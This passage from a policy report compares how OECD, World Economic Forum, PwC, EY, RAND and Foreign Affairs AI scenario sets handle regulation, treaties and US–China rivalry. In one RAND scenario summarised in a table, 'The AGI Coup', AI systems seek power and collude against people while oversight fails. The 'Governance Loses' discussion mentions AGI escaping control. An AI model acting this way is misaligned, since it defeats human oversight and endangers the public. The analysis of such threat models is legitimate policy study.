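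Not every OECD scenario can be combined with every form of governance, because governance also affects capability. The Progress Accelerates scenario, for example, makes no sense alongside a well-enforced ban on training larger models. The Government Office for Science had experts remove such incoherent combinations before anyone used its scenarios, but users of the OECD set have to find them themselves.

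They also have to decide why a scenario happened. If AI stops improving for technical reasons, money and engineers will gradually move elsewhere, and a government can plan for a long plateau. If a treaty stops it, companies may still have the chips and knowledge to continue, and progress could resume soon after the treaty failed. The nine scores would be identical in 2030, but a government relying on the plateau would be taking a much bigger risk if a treaty had caused it.

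The descriptions of capability implicitly include some governance. In Progress Slows, people review the AI's important decisions because it is not reliable enough to act without review, but a law could require the same review of a far better system. The specialists interviewed for the paper noted that the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice and could vary greatly between futures.

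The larger difficulty is that users will fill the gap differently. Suppose a labour ministry and a finance ministry both adopt Progress Continues. The labour ministry assumes that the law will require a qualified person to approve AI's work in medicine, accounting and law, and forecasts modest job losses. The finance ministry assumes no such law and forecasts large savings from automation. Both can truthfully cite the same OECD scenario. A cabinet that combines the two forecasts will plan for large savings and modest job losses, although neither ministry's analysis describes a future with both.

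Attaching a few specific settings to each 2026 capability scenario would be more useful than crossing those scenarios with the four from 2024. The settings could include whether developers need a licence, whether the US and China have a verified agreement, and whether chips are under embargo. Crossing the two sets would give a manageable 16 combinations, but it would not solve the problem, because the 2024 axes show whether governance succeeded, and the effort needed for success depends on how capable the AI is. A liability law that is adequate for Simple AI Agents might do very little about superintelligence. Until the OECD supplies these settings, ministries that share the scenarios should at least agree on those three before they begin.

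## World Economic Forum and consultancy scenarios: regulation as a business condition

The OECD's scenarios vary what AI can do and leave governance to the reader. The World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Futures: Competitiveness in 2030* does nearly the reverse. Its two axes, geopolitical volatility and regulatory stringency, both concern governance, and AI is not a variable. The Forum, which brings executives and politicians together each year in Davos, published it with the consultancy Accenture in June 2025. It covers the whole economy, in 12 sectors from agriculture to finance. The Forum has since published two scenario sets that do vary technology, but neither keeps regulation as an axis.

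### Strict rules in calm and volatile worlds

Crossing the two axes gives four scenarios, which Shine and Karunska, in *Competitiveness in an age of uncertainty*, summarise for the Forum.

| | Volatile geopolitics | Stable geopolitics |
|---|---|---|
| Strict regulation | **Fortress Economics:** governments protect their own economies, alliances are uncertain, and states use resources and rules as weapons. | **Negotiated Order:** business is more predictable, and companies compete partly by navigating and influencing regulation. |
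| Light regulation | **Survival of the Fastest:** markets fracture, safeguards are weak, and standards race to the bottom. | **Fluid Order:** open competition speeds up innovation and growth, until weak safeguards and unequal gains erode prosperity. |

The volatility axis covers how far governments turn to protectionism and strategic competition, and the stringency axis covers how much oversight they impose on business. The axes are independent, so domestic regulation can be strict or light at any level of great-power rivalry. Half of the scenarios are set in a calm world, a possibility that the 2026 UK revision leaves out.

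International coordination has no axis of its own. It is poor in both volatile scenarios, where alliances are shaky or markets fragmented, so it varies loosely with rivalry. In the stable scenarios, it is less clear what governments have agreed, if anything. Companies in Negotiated Order profit from "cross-border regulatory arbitrage", moving business to wherever the rules suit them, which is profitable only if rules differ between countries. Negotiated Order therefore comes close to one of the futures missing from a cooperation–conflict axis, in which relations are calm but countries have strict, mismatched rules. The set has no scenario in which hostile powers keep a treaty.

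Shine and Karunska also report that Fluid Order would help all 12 sectors, while the two volatile scenarios would hurt most of them. Health care and education would fare better than most because they already work under heavy regulation and mainly serve people in their own country. Information technology and finance depend less on physical trade, but they are hurt when data and skilled people cannot cross borders or when governments calibrate the rules badly.

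### One level of strictness or many

The "regulatory stringency" axis must be closer to an average across countries, or to the direction in which most governments are moving, because arbitrage would be impossible if every country had the same rules. Shine and Karunska describe the axis as running from "regulatory tightening" to easing, which fits the second reading.

The stringency axis leaves out a problem that companies complain about. In *The future of global competitiveness*, Karunska and Shine (2025) asked four executives what was disrupting their industries. Bart Brouwer of the Dutch bank ING named geopolitical risk, partly because it increases "regulatory fragmentation" and so makes compliance harder for banks that work in several countries. Ten mild but contradictory sets of rules could easily cost such a bank more than one strict set shared by all ten countries, yet the ten mild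 sets would count as light regulation on the stringency axis.

Averaging across countries can also hide differences in AI regulation. The average is moderate if the European Union and the United States both regulate AI moderately, or if the European Union regulates it strictly and the United States hardly at all. Only in the second case does a developer have to choose between building a separate European product, following European rules everywhere, and leaving the European market. Averaging across industries causes a similar problem, because a government can tighten its banking rules and loosen its AI rules in the same year.

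It is also unclear which rules count as regulation. In Fortress Economics, states use "rules and policy tools" as weapons, so some of the strictness may consist of trade restrictions. The American chip rule of November 2026, for example, would presumably count as stricter regulation. To that extent, the regulation axis includes some of the tools states use against their rivals. An AI company could read Fortress Economics as a world of tough safety law or tough export controls, and would need to prepare differently for each.

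Regulation can also help businesses. Jean-Pascal Clémençon of the energy company TotalEnergies told Karunska and Shine that "incentive-based regulation" was one reason for America's advantage in petrochemicals.

Giving the US, the EU and China each their own level of regulation would have produced eight combinations, or 16 with volatility added, far too many for a matrix. But the paper could have kept its four stories and used a few sentences to state which of the three powers was strict in each one, and about what.

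### Technology replaces regulation

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy: Geoeconomics and Technology in 2030*, published in December 2025, keeps a geopolitical axis and combines it with one for technology adoption, which is either fast and widespread or slow and concentrated. The technologies include AI, robotics and autonomous systems.

With stable geopolitics, fast adoption leads to Digitalized Order, where global growth passes 4% a year, and slow adoption leads to Cautious Stability, where the AI bubble bursts and growth stays at 2–3%. With volatile geopolitics, fast adoption leads to Tech-based Survival, in which companies use technology to offset the costs of trade wars and conflict. Slow adoption leads to Geotech Spheres, where countries trade mainly with their closest allies and growth stalls or turns negative.

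The geopolitical axis combines coordination (whether countries share rules) with rivalry (how prone they are to conflict). The World Economic Forum defines one pole as "stable, predictable and rules-based" and the other as "volatile, conflict-prone and fragmented". As a result, two scenarios with different levels of rivalry are both classed as stable. In Digitalized Order, the US and China strike a "grand bargain" that stops their trade war from escalating, but they remain strategic rivals. In Cautious Stability, competition over technology has eased because slow adoption gives the major blocs less to compete for.

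Digitalized Order includes rivals who reach a bargain, which the June set could not. In the December set, regulation is an outcome that mostly follows geopolitics. The Forum lists compatible regulations and harmonised standards among the business opportunities in the stable scenarios. In the volatile ones, blocs write competing rules or discriminate against foreign companies. The December scenarios therefore cover how well countries' rules match, which the June axis left out, but they contain much less detail on how strict those rules are and no longer vary strictness systematically.

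Suppose a company that sells software for reading X-rays expects the world to be volatile. It can compare two futures in the June set. In Fortress Economics, it needs approval from strict regulators in each bloc, some of whom may use the process to keep foreign products out. In Survival of the Fastest, it can sell almost at once, but so can careless competitors, and one bad product could put hospitals off all such software.

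In the December set, both futures fall under Tech-based Survival if hospitals adopt the software quickly. The World Economic Forum writes that technology spreads in this scenario either with government support or because of "lax and lagging regulation", yet it advises companies there to invest in "multi-bloc regulatory compliance". Whether this is good advice depends on how strict regulators are, which the set does not vary. It is good advice if they are strict, but if they are lax, the X-ray company will have paid for a large legal department while its competitors spent the money on engineers.

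The two sets have eight stories between them, exactly enough to cover every combination of three axes with two settings each. If the Forum had crossed geopolitics, regulation and technology in a single set, each December scenario would have had a strict version and a light one. Eight stories are a lot to discuss in one workshop, and the June set was written for a different purpose. But a company can still make the split itself by taking the December scenario that worries it most and running it under both strict and light regulation.

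A survey helps to explain why regulation is no longer an axis. In July and August 2025 the Forum asked 25 chief strategy officers which trends would most affect multinational companies over the next five years. Eighteen picked the commercial use of AI and other new technologies, 13 picked geoeconomic fragmentation, and eight picked rising government intervention in the economy. The top two became the axes. With so few respondents, a handful of different answers could have changed the order. The Forum also asked only about impact, not uncertainty. The option on government intervention referred to industrial policy, investments and controls, so nobody was asked directly about rules for AI.

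The Forum still uses policy as an axis in its energy scenarios. These belong to the same series as the December set, *Scenarios for the Global Economy*, and the series page lists their two dimensions as energy competitiveness and sustainability policy. The Forum evidently thinks executives can work with a policy axis when the subject is energy, and it could have used AI policy as an axis too.

### Rules that lag when AI is fast

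The World Economic Forum's third set, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy: AI and Talent in 2030* (January 2026), crosses AI progress (exponential or incremental) with workforce readiness (widespread or limited). Neither regulation nor geopolitics is an axis. Exponential progress leads to Supercharged Progress if readiness is widespread and to The Age of Displacement if it is limited. Incremental progress leads to Co-Pilot Economy if readiness is widespread and to Stalled Progress if it is limited.

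Each story has a paragraph on policy, so it is easy to find out where regulation went.

| Scenario | AI progress | Domestic regulation | International coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Lags behind the technology | None described |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Attempts at restriction give way to competition | Talks on safety standards are deadlocked |
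| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | AI standards and privacy rules multiply | Some countries harmonise, others restrict or nationalise |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Many regulators tighten the rules | Limited |

Regulation and coordination are both outcomes in these scenarios. Rivalry barely appears outside details such as the geopolitical restrictions on computing power in The Age of Displacement.

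In the third column, regulation is weak or late whenever AI advances quickly, and it grows whenever AI advances slowly. This pattern is more troubling than the missing axis. It may turn out to be right, since laws take time to write, but the World Economic Forum offers little argument for it beyond the remark that competition makes restrictions "economically and politically untenable". Because the set has no story in which fast-moving AI is regulated effectively, a reader could conclude that it cannot be. The set also makes it hard to tell whether strict rules hold AI back. In Stalled Progress, the main causes of slow progress are a shortage of skills, expensive computing power and the limits of existing models, and regulators become more cautious after AI companies lose much of their market value.

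The gap also affects the business advice. The Forum recommends investing in "agentic workflows", in which AI systems carry out a series of tasks largely on their own, and calls this a "no-regret" move. But a bank that rebuilt its lending department around such systems might regret it very much if a law soon afterwards required a qualified person to approve each loan. If one scenario had combined fast AI with strict law, the Forum would have had to consider that case before calling the move safe.

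### PwC's good, middling and bad futures

Accounting and consulting firms have written their own scenario sets, which leave even less room for governance to vary. PwC's *Value in motion* (2025) estimates how AI and climate change could affect the world economy by 2035. In Trust-Based Transformation, global standards help companies and countries trust one another, companies use AI responsibly, and emissions fall. In Tense Transition, national and regional interests come first and technology becomes fragmented. In Turbulent Times, conflict and instability destroy trust in technology, and AI eliminates more work than it creates.

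PwC's *Value in motion* gives each scenario "correlated and logically consistent assumptions" about AI, climate and politics. In practice, nearly everything improves or deteriorates together, so the scenarios merge all three governance factors.

The modellers changed many assumptions at once between scenarios. They raised an index of the "level and efficacy" of AI regulation, which runs from 0 to 100, slightly for the good future and lowered it slightly for the bad one. About two-thirds of companies have fully responsible AI practices in Trust-Based Transformation, while about two-thirds have none beyond the legal minimum in Turbulent Times. Climate policy follows a path to 1.5°C of warming in the good future, a path to 2.5°C in the bad one, and a mixture by region in the middle one.

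In the best case, AI adds up to 15 percentage points to global output over the decade. Once the model includes climate costs, PwC expects output in Tense Transition to end only 5% above business as usual, and in Turbulent Times it could fall below. PwC concludes in its press release that the gains from AI depend on responsible deployment, clear governance and trust. That may well be true, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributes, because PwC assumed from the start that all three would rise together.

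If trust, regulation and cooperation can each be good, middling or bad, there are 27 combinations. PwC's three scenarios cover only the three in which all the factors match. An especially useful addition would combine strict, well-enforced regulation with the companies in Turbulent Times, most of which do only what the law requires. The damage such companies cause depends heavily on the law, and under strict rules they might still test their systems carefully. Because PwC weakens regulation and corporate behaviour at the same time, its scenarios don't show whether strong regulation could make up for poor corporate behaviour.

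The bundle also hides trade-offs. A government may have to accept weaker standards than it wants in order to get an international agreement, or refuse the agreement to keep its own rules. In PwC's good future, it gets the agreement and keeps its rules. Officials who worked only with these three scenarios would learn that regulation, cooperation and trust are all desirable, but not which to give up when they cannot have all three.

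PwC could separate the factors with its existing model, where regulation is already a separate input, by rerunning Turbulent Times with a high score for regulation and the other inputs unchanged. The result would still depend partly on judgement. The modellers set the strength of each link by "T-shirt sizing", from extra small to extra large, with each size twice as strong as the one below, and they estimated the mix of responsible and reckless companies by talking to PwC's own specialists. The rerun would at least show how much of the difference between the futures those specialists attribute to law.

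### EY's regulated future

*Four Futures of AI*, from EY, another of the large accounting firms, describes four ways "technology, regulation and market power" could develop by 2030. It does not arrange them along axes. In Growth, AI improves steadily and companies hand more routine work to AI agents. In Transform, artificial general intelligence completely changes how companies work. In Constraint, regulation and public distrust slow adoption. In Collapse, a single company dominates AI.

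The design is roughly a base case, Growth, and three departures from it, each of which pushes one of the three factors to an extreme. It has an advantage over PwC's bundle because it gives regulation its own scenario. But strict regulation appears only alongside fairly disappointing AI, so the set does not show how a licensing law would work on the powerful systems in Transform, or whether regulators could control the monopoly in Collapse.

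Even in the Constraint scenario of EY's *Unlocking Possibilities*, regulation changes alongside other conditions. AI trading systems malfunction, medical AI makes wrong diagnoses, and the public demands stricter rules. If a hospital then stops using AI, the cause could be the new law or the wrong diagnoses, and a company estimating the cost of regulation cannot separate the two. Regulation is best labelled an outcome because the rules are a response to the failures, although EY names it among the three things that vary. The business version omits coordination between countries and rivalry between great powers.

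*Four AI futures for enterprise tech* (2025), from the technology news publication The Information, reports a survey built on EY's four futures and answered by 261 of the publication's readers. Only 20% named regulation among the most important drivers of AI in business, and 12% named geopolitics. But 51% expected to need different AI strategies in different markets because rules vary from region to region. This suggests a gap in EY's futures, none of which is about this variation. The respondents differ a good deal from the Forum's strategy officers, who were asked about multinationals. Almost half of the readers surveyed worked for companies with revenue below $10 million, which may explain why so few named geopolitics.

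Other consultancies have left regulation out of their axes, either on purpose or by choosing a different subject. Deloitte acknowledges "many questions" about the regulation of generative AI, but its axes are two results of using the technology, whether companies meet their performance goals and whether the benefits are widely shared. Consultancy.uk's *Nextcontinent* (2026) describes a set by the consulting network Nextcontinent that crosses human control of AI with the concentration of computing power. In one of its scenarios, highly centralised AI comes with worldwide governance, and in another, each nation supervises its own models. Coordination therefore depends partly on who owns the computers, and the set has no scenario in which a common treaty binds countries with separate AI systems.

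The table applies the five labels to the Forum's three sets and to the two from PwC and EY.

| Set | What the authors vary | Domestic regulation | International coordination | Great-power rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, June 2025 | Geopolitical volatility, regulatory stringency | Separate | Loosely merged with rivalry | Separate from regulation |
| World Economic Forum, December 2025 | Geopolitical stability, technology adoption | Outcome | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination |
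| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | AI progress, workforce readiness | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome, in a few details |
| PwC | A bundle of assumptions about AI, climate and politics | Merged | Merged | Merged |
| EY | Technology, regulation and market power, without axes | Outcome | Absent | Absent |

### What a company can change

Companies can prepare for a strict law, move elsewhere to avoid it or lobby against it, but they seldom get to write one. Yin Zou of the logistics company DHL told Karunska and Shine that AI gives firms "a controllable competitive advantage", while geopolitics and trade policy are external. Scenario planning is meant for conditions that the client does not control, which is a good reason to make regulation an axis. The June 2025 set follows this reasoning and includes the kind of strictly regulated future that British health or education officials could not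 find in their own government's policy-off scenarios.

The same client can also push authors the other way. Executives want to know what to do now, and they can do more about training staff or choosing software than about a treaty, so workforce readiness makes an attractive axis. Some futures also look useless to a business. In *Beyond Tomorrow*, Nikolaus Lang (2026) of the Boston Consulting Group argues that an AI-powered paradise and a global collapse brought on by war and cyberwarfare are "tail risks" that should not anchor a company's planning. That is sensible for a company, because no corporate strategy would do much good after a collapse. But a defence ministry exists largely to prevent such a collapse, so it should be wary of borrowing a scenario set that omits it.

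The firms also have something to sell. EY's page on the four futures promotes its service for redesigning companies around AI agents, and PwC released its research along with a new brand identity. This gives them a reason to prefer futures in which a well-advised company can prosper, but it does not determine what they write. In one of Deloitte's scenarios, for example, the AI bubble bursts, and companies that moved cautiously are better placed than those that rushed.

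EY rewrote its four futures for American federal, state and local governments, which allows an unusually direct test of how much the client matters. Regulation, a condition for companies to adapt to in the business version, becomes a choice for officials. For Constraint, the business version recommends operating models flexible enough to adapt to changing AI rules. *Will government shape AI's future — or will AI shape government?* (2026) tells officials facing the same future to require testing for high-risk uses, keep audit trails and set up incident reporting before a crisis forces them to. For Collapse, EY advises companies to avoid relying on a single AI provider, and governments to require AI systems to work together so that customers can switch.

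The four stories stayed the same, however, and they suit the new readers less well. A state legislature that wants to know what mandatory testing would achieve can try the idea out in Growth, Transform or Collapse, but not in Constraint, where stricter rules are already in place. The advice to governments for Constraint includes "coordinate across jurisdictions", which in a brochure for Washington, state capitals and city halls mostly means coordination inside the United States. The introduction treats American "dominance on the global stage" as a policy goal, and none of the four futures covers what happens if other countries regulate differently or resist American dominance.

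## RAND and Foreign Affairs: rivalry divided into finer questions

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and the magazine *Foreign Affairs* have published scenarios for American policymakers that are mainly about competition with China. The UK sets make that competition part of one score, but these two divide it into separate questions. RAND's scenarios differ in how many actors build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and which countries gain power from it. The *Foreign Affairs* scenarios differ in how much there is to win, how long a lead would last, and whether China is trying to take it. Neither set has an axis for regulation or international agreements, although RAND began with something close to one.

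### From governance to centralisation

RAND's first set, *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), has four scenarios that differ by who controls AI. In the first, American companies develop AI without meaningful regulation. In the second, the American government takes over through nationalisation and comprehensive rules. In the third, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, and in the fourth, governments, companies and universities form an international consortium. Domestic regulation therefore differs sharply between the first two scenarios, and the fourth has strong coordination.

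When the team turned to AGI, it at first grouped its scenarios under the headings "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses", and used these early scenarios in interviews with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. In the winning scenarios, people keep AGI under control or stop its development. In the losing ones, AGI escapes control, one country or alliance monopolises it, or nonstate groups use it to create anarchy. Like the OECD's 2024 matrix, these headings showed whether governance worked but not what any government had done.

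The interviewees regularly raised the separate question of how many actors would be able to build AGI. Many thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, and that a world with many would put AGI in untrustworthy hands. The final set, published in July 2025, makes this question one of its two axes. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines centralised and decentralised development with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, AGI strengthens its adversaries, AGI weakens both, or development stops before anyone finishes. It includes a story for each of the eight combinations.

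| Scenario | Developers | Result | Main extra assumptions | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several | US gains | Defence keeps pace with attack; AGI is reliable | The US and EU share rules and deny chips to rivals |
| Cold War 2 | Several | Adversaries gain | AGI is too expensive for all but large firms and states | The US and China fund AI, block each other's supplies and barely coordinate |
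| The Wild Frontier | Several | Both lose | AGI is cheap and easy to copy | Export controls fail and regulation is weak |
| The Corked Bottle | Several | Development halts | An early accident frightens governments | A treaty allows monitoring of data centres, but the US and China evade it |
| The New '90s | One | US gains | Attack is easier than defence; rivals are over a year behind | The US government directly controls AI development |
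| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China gains | AGI suits centralised states and gives rulers honest advice | China exports surveillance systems; the US turns to protectionism |
| The AGI Coup | One | Both lose | AI systems seek power and work together against people | Militaries adopt AGI quickly, and oversight fails |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Development halts | China fears permanent decline | The US restricts chips, and China may use force over Taiwan |

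The US government has the most control in The New '90s, where it directs development in close partnership with companies. No government takes ownership of a developer in any of the eight scenarios, though RAND's 2023 set included nationalisation and the interviewers had asked about it. Allies coordinate in the first scenario, but rivals reach an agreement only in The Corked Bottle.

That agreement appears only where several actors are developing AGI, and war only where one leads. The axes don't require this. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China accepts a treaty because it is behind, and the tense parity in Cold War 2 could also end in fighting over Taiwan. The two "halted" scenarios therefore differ in both the number of developers and the reason for stopping. It is also doubtful that development halts in either one. Both powers continue to fund AGI development in The Corked Bottle,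 and the description of Mushroom Cloud Computing goes no further than the danger of war.

### Why few developers can mean strict rules or none

Pavel and colleagues give several causes of centralisation. Building AGI might be so expensive that few can afford it, export controls might keep chips from everyone else, a government might restrict who can do the research, or countries might pool their work in a coalition. These all lead to the same position on the axis, but to very different governance. A regulator can attach safety conditions to licences if a licensing law has limited the number of developers, but there may be no regulator at all if the limit comes from high costs.

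Policymakers can learn something from centralisation that they would not learn from a regulation axis, because a dozen strictly regulated developers are still harder to inspect than two. RAND chose it partly because American policy can influence it. But centralisation can't serve as a proxy for regulation, and neither could the UK's distribution score. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also uses concentration of development in its scenarios.

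The other axis, "who gains", makes the role of governance harder to see because it describes a result. Each result rests on assumptions about what led to it, and governance is often one of them. For example, the US leads in both the Coalition scenario and The New '90s, but the government takes control only in The New '90s, where AI favours attackers and wide access would be dangerous. The two scenarios also differ in American self-reliance and the size of the lead, so a reader cannot tell how much of the American advantage comes from state control, or whether a licensing law would have worked equally well.

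Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes are not fully independent, that they chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and that most interviewees were AI experts, who may have emphasised technical factors.

### Three parts of a race

Sullivan and Feldman's essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, offers a tidier framework. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, previously built AI systems for the US government.

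Its first axis is whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or to "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is impressive but uneven and eventually reaches a limit, at least for a time. The second is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, for instance by stealing a model or training a cheaper one to imitate it. The third is whether China is racing to build the most capable AI or concentrating on using and selling existing AI.

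| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use an unrivalled lead responsibly |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences and keep AI from rogue actors |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide what to do with a brief lead |
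| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain a long innovation race |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turn a comfortable lead into shared gains |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems faster than Chinese ones |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

Sullivan and Feldman describe all eight worlds that their three axes can produce. Twelve pairs of worlds differ on exactly one axis, four for each axis, so a reader can change one condition and see how the advice changes.

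The axes separate the stakes of a race, how long a lead would last, and what the rival intends. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) had broken down the case for an American race in a similar way. It points out that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage, and that racing is not urgent if countries such as China are not planning to build AGI quickly. A single rivalry score would not show which of these conditions was missing.

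### World One and World Two

In World One, superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, great secrecy and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act. The government would have to choose between putting development under one organisation, which is easier to secure, and keeping several laboratories in competition. Officials would make export controls as tight as they could enforce. The two countries might also agree to limit development while safety work caught up, but each would distrust the other, struggle to check compliance and stand to gain by cheating.

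World Two changes only China's behaviour. The US no longer needs a Manhattan Project, although it should still protect its models and keep China from buying the intellectual property of AI companies that fail. It can slow down on its own to let safety work keep pace, and share its best systems selectively with allies. For domestic policy, the essay recommends "sensible regulation" and a new social contract to spread the gains.

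World Two includes ordinary safety regulation, while World One has controls on chips and secrets and possibly a state takeover. Sullivan thinks a country can adopt safety rules even while its rival is racing, although this division might suggest otherwise. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he compared AI to early railways, where trains could run fast only after government and industry had agreed on basic rules. The eight worlds can't be used to test that argument, because a test would need two versions of World One, with and without strict safety law.

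The question matters because American politicians already use the race to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

World Seven shows why it was worth dividing rivalry into finer questions. China is racing in both World Seven and World One, so a scale that recorded only how hard China was competing would not distinguish them. But AI in World Seven is bounded and easy to copy, and the advice is nearly the reverse of World One's. Secrecy achieves little, export controls are less useful and can even do harm, and the United States might do best to release safe versions of key systems openly.

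### Regulation and treaties as advice

Under the five labels, regulation and coordination are mostly outcomes in both sets, but the *Foreign Affairs* essay recommends them as responses to each world rather than predicting them.

| Set | Domestic regulation | International coordination | Great-power rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues (2025) | Outcome | Outcome | Merged with the number of developers; war is an outcome |
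| Sullivan and Feldman | Outcome for the US, as recommended policy; absent for other countries | Outcome, as recommended policy | Separate for China's race to the frontier; wider competition held fixed |

RAND's entry for rivalry is "merged" because RAND defines its decentralised scenarios as a tight race between several actors. But it applies this definition loosely, since the AGI Coup scenario is in the "one actor leads" row even though it describes a few companies racing each other.

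The *Foreign Affairs* essay has a separate axis for whether China races to the frontier, but the US and China compete in every world. When China is not racing, it copies American breakthroughs and sells cheap systems abroad. World Six comes closest to calm relations, but even there China tries to turn American inventions into cheap commodities.

Treating American regulation as a response makes sense for readers in Washington, who can influence it. But none of the essay's worlds includes strict foreign laws as a condition that American strategy must take into account.

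Classifying treaties as a response is harder to defend because they need the other side's consent. Sullivan told PBS that it took nearly a year to negotiate a simple agreement between Biden and Xi Jinping to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan said in October 2026 that China was not ready for a deal on pacing the development of the most advanced AI. If China's willingness to race deserves an axis because Washington cannot decide it, then China's willingness to sign a treaty deserves one for the same reason.

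### When a policy changes the world

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American decisions can affect which world arrives, "at least on the margins". The tighter US export controls are, the harder it is for China to catch up. Beijing will decide whether to race based partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. Sullivan and Feldman also expect that if the US reached superintelligence in World Two, China would start racing overnight, making that world close to World One.

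Sullivan's figures show how much policy might matter. According to the Harvard Crimson, Sullivan estimates that China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. The American rule of November 2026 targeted remote access. How hard it is for China to catch up therefore depends partly on how well Washington enforces its rules.

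This complicates the essay's advice that officials start with the world they think most likely, test each policy there, guard against the worst cases, and look for policies that work in several worlds. That advice is sound unless a policy changes how likely each world is, in which case the advice can mislead.

Officials might compare a crash programme to build superintelligence with a more restrained one. The numbers here are invented, and 10 is the best result for the US.

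| Programme | Result if China races | Result if China does not race | Chance that China races | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 4 | 9 | 80% | 5.0 |
| Restrained | 2 | 8 | 20% | 6.8 |

The crash programme does better in both worlds, so it passes every test applied to one world at a time. But it also makes China much more likely to race, so it does worse on average. In this example, it would still be the better choice if it raised the chance of a Chinese race from 20% to anything below 44%. Whether the danger is real therefore depends on how strongly Beijing reacts, which the essay leaves open.

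The same applies to rules and treaties. American export controls are an outside condition for Malaysia, but not for the White House. Readers who can influence the condition need to ask how their policy would change it in each world, as well as how the policy would perform there. The essay does some of this in World Three, where the value of export controls depends on why catching up is easy. The controls would be almost useless if China had its own chips, but could still delay China if Chinese companies were copying American models.

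### Futures seen from Washington

The eight worlds in the *Foreign Affairs* essay differ on whether China is racing but not on whether the United States is, since that is for the essay's American readers to decide. A Chinese planner would need to ask about the United States instead, and a British planner would need to ask about both countries, which would double the number of worlds to 16.

RAND's results also depend on an American point of view. Cold War 2 describes rough economic and military parity, but RAND counts it as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States has lost its edge. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth possible result, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everyone else, but they don't make it a separate category because one side usually gains more. A country outside the contest might care less about which side gained more than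 about how far both had pulled ahead.

In *The AI Divide*, also published in *Foreign Affairs*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) consider the rivalry from the position of countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom. They describe three strategies: ally closely with one great power, play the two against each other, or try to build advanced AI at home. The right choice depends heavily on whether Washington and Beijing keep selling their best systems abroad. Neither American set has an axis for this, because for American readers it is another policy choice. Access can also depend on matters unrelated to AI. In December 2025, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards.

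Third countries do not set the rules in any of the 16 American scenarios. European regulators help write them in RAND's Coalition scenario, but as partners in a US-led order. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, other countries are mostly allies to work with or markets to win.

Winter-Levy and Leicht partly support leaving such futures out. They write that the US and China have 90% of the world's computing power and that other countries' views on regulation carry little weight with leading developers. But they see leverage in the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could, for example, refuse to supply chips or chipmaking equipment to developers that reject outside safety tests. That may be unlikely, but RAND chose its scenarios for their impact and included a coup by AI systems.

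### Is China racing?

Critics of the race narrative question an assumption that both sets rely on to some degree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the argument that the US–China race began as a fiction and largely remains one. On this view, the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West, and the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also describes the race as a narrative that has taken hold in America and warns that an actual race would be "profoundly dangerous".

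The *Foreign Affairs* framework can withstand much of this criticism because China is not racing in half of the framework's worlds. RAND's set is more vulnerable to it because most of its scenarios involve rivalry with China. RAND assumes that the underlying contest is unchanged even after the accident and treaty in The Corked Bottle.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds the evidence too mixed for a yes-or-no answer. It describes China's approach as "messy and still-developing", with AGI rising on Beijing's list of priorities but not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Sullivan and Feldman had already accepted that Chinese institutions may act differently from one another, but they argue that the country as a whole will come close to one pattern or the other, and that planners can treat a middle course as a change in the odds. That works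 for estimating how soon China might catch up but less well for diplomacy, because a government that cares mainly about adoption might sign a treaty that its most ambitious laboratories would try to evade.

CNAS also disputes that building AGI automatically brings dominance, because a country would still have to find valuable uses for it that cost less than the alternatives. Pavel and colleagues similarly concede that, in their Coalition scenario, it is unclear whether a technical lead would bring a geopolitical advantage or a close follower would do just as well.

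Neither set has an axis for competition between American companies. If the critics are right that this is the main race, the most useful scenario to add is one in which Congress slows all the American developers at once and China, which was never racing, does not speed up.

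## Centre for Future Generations and CIGI: governance as a response to technology

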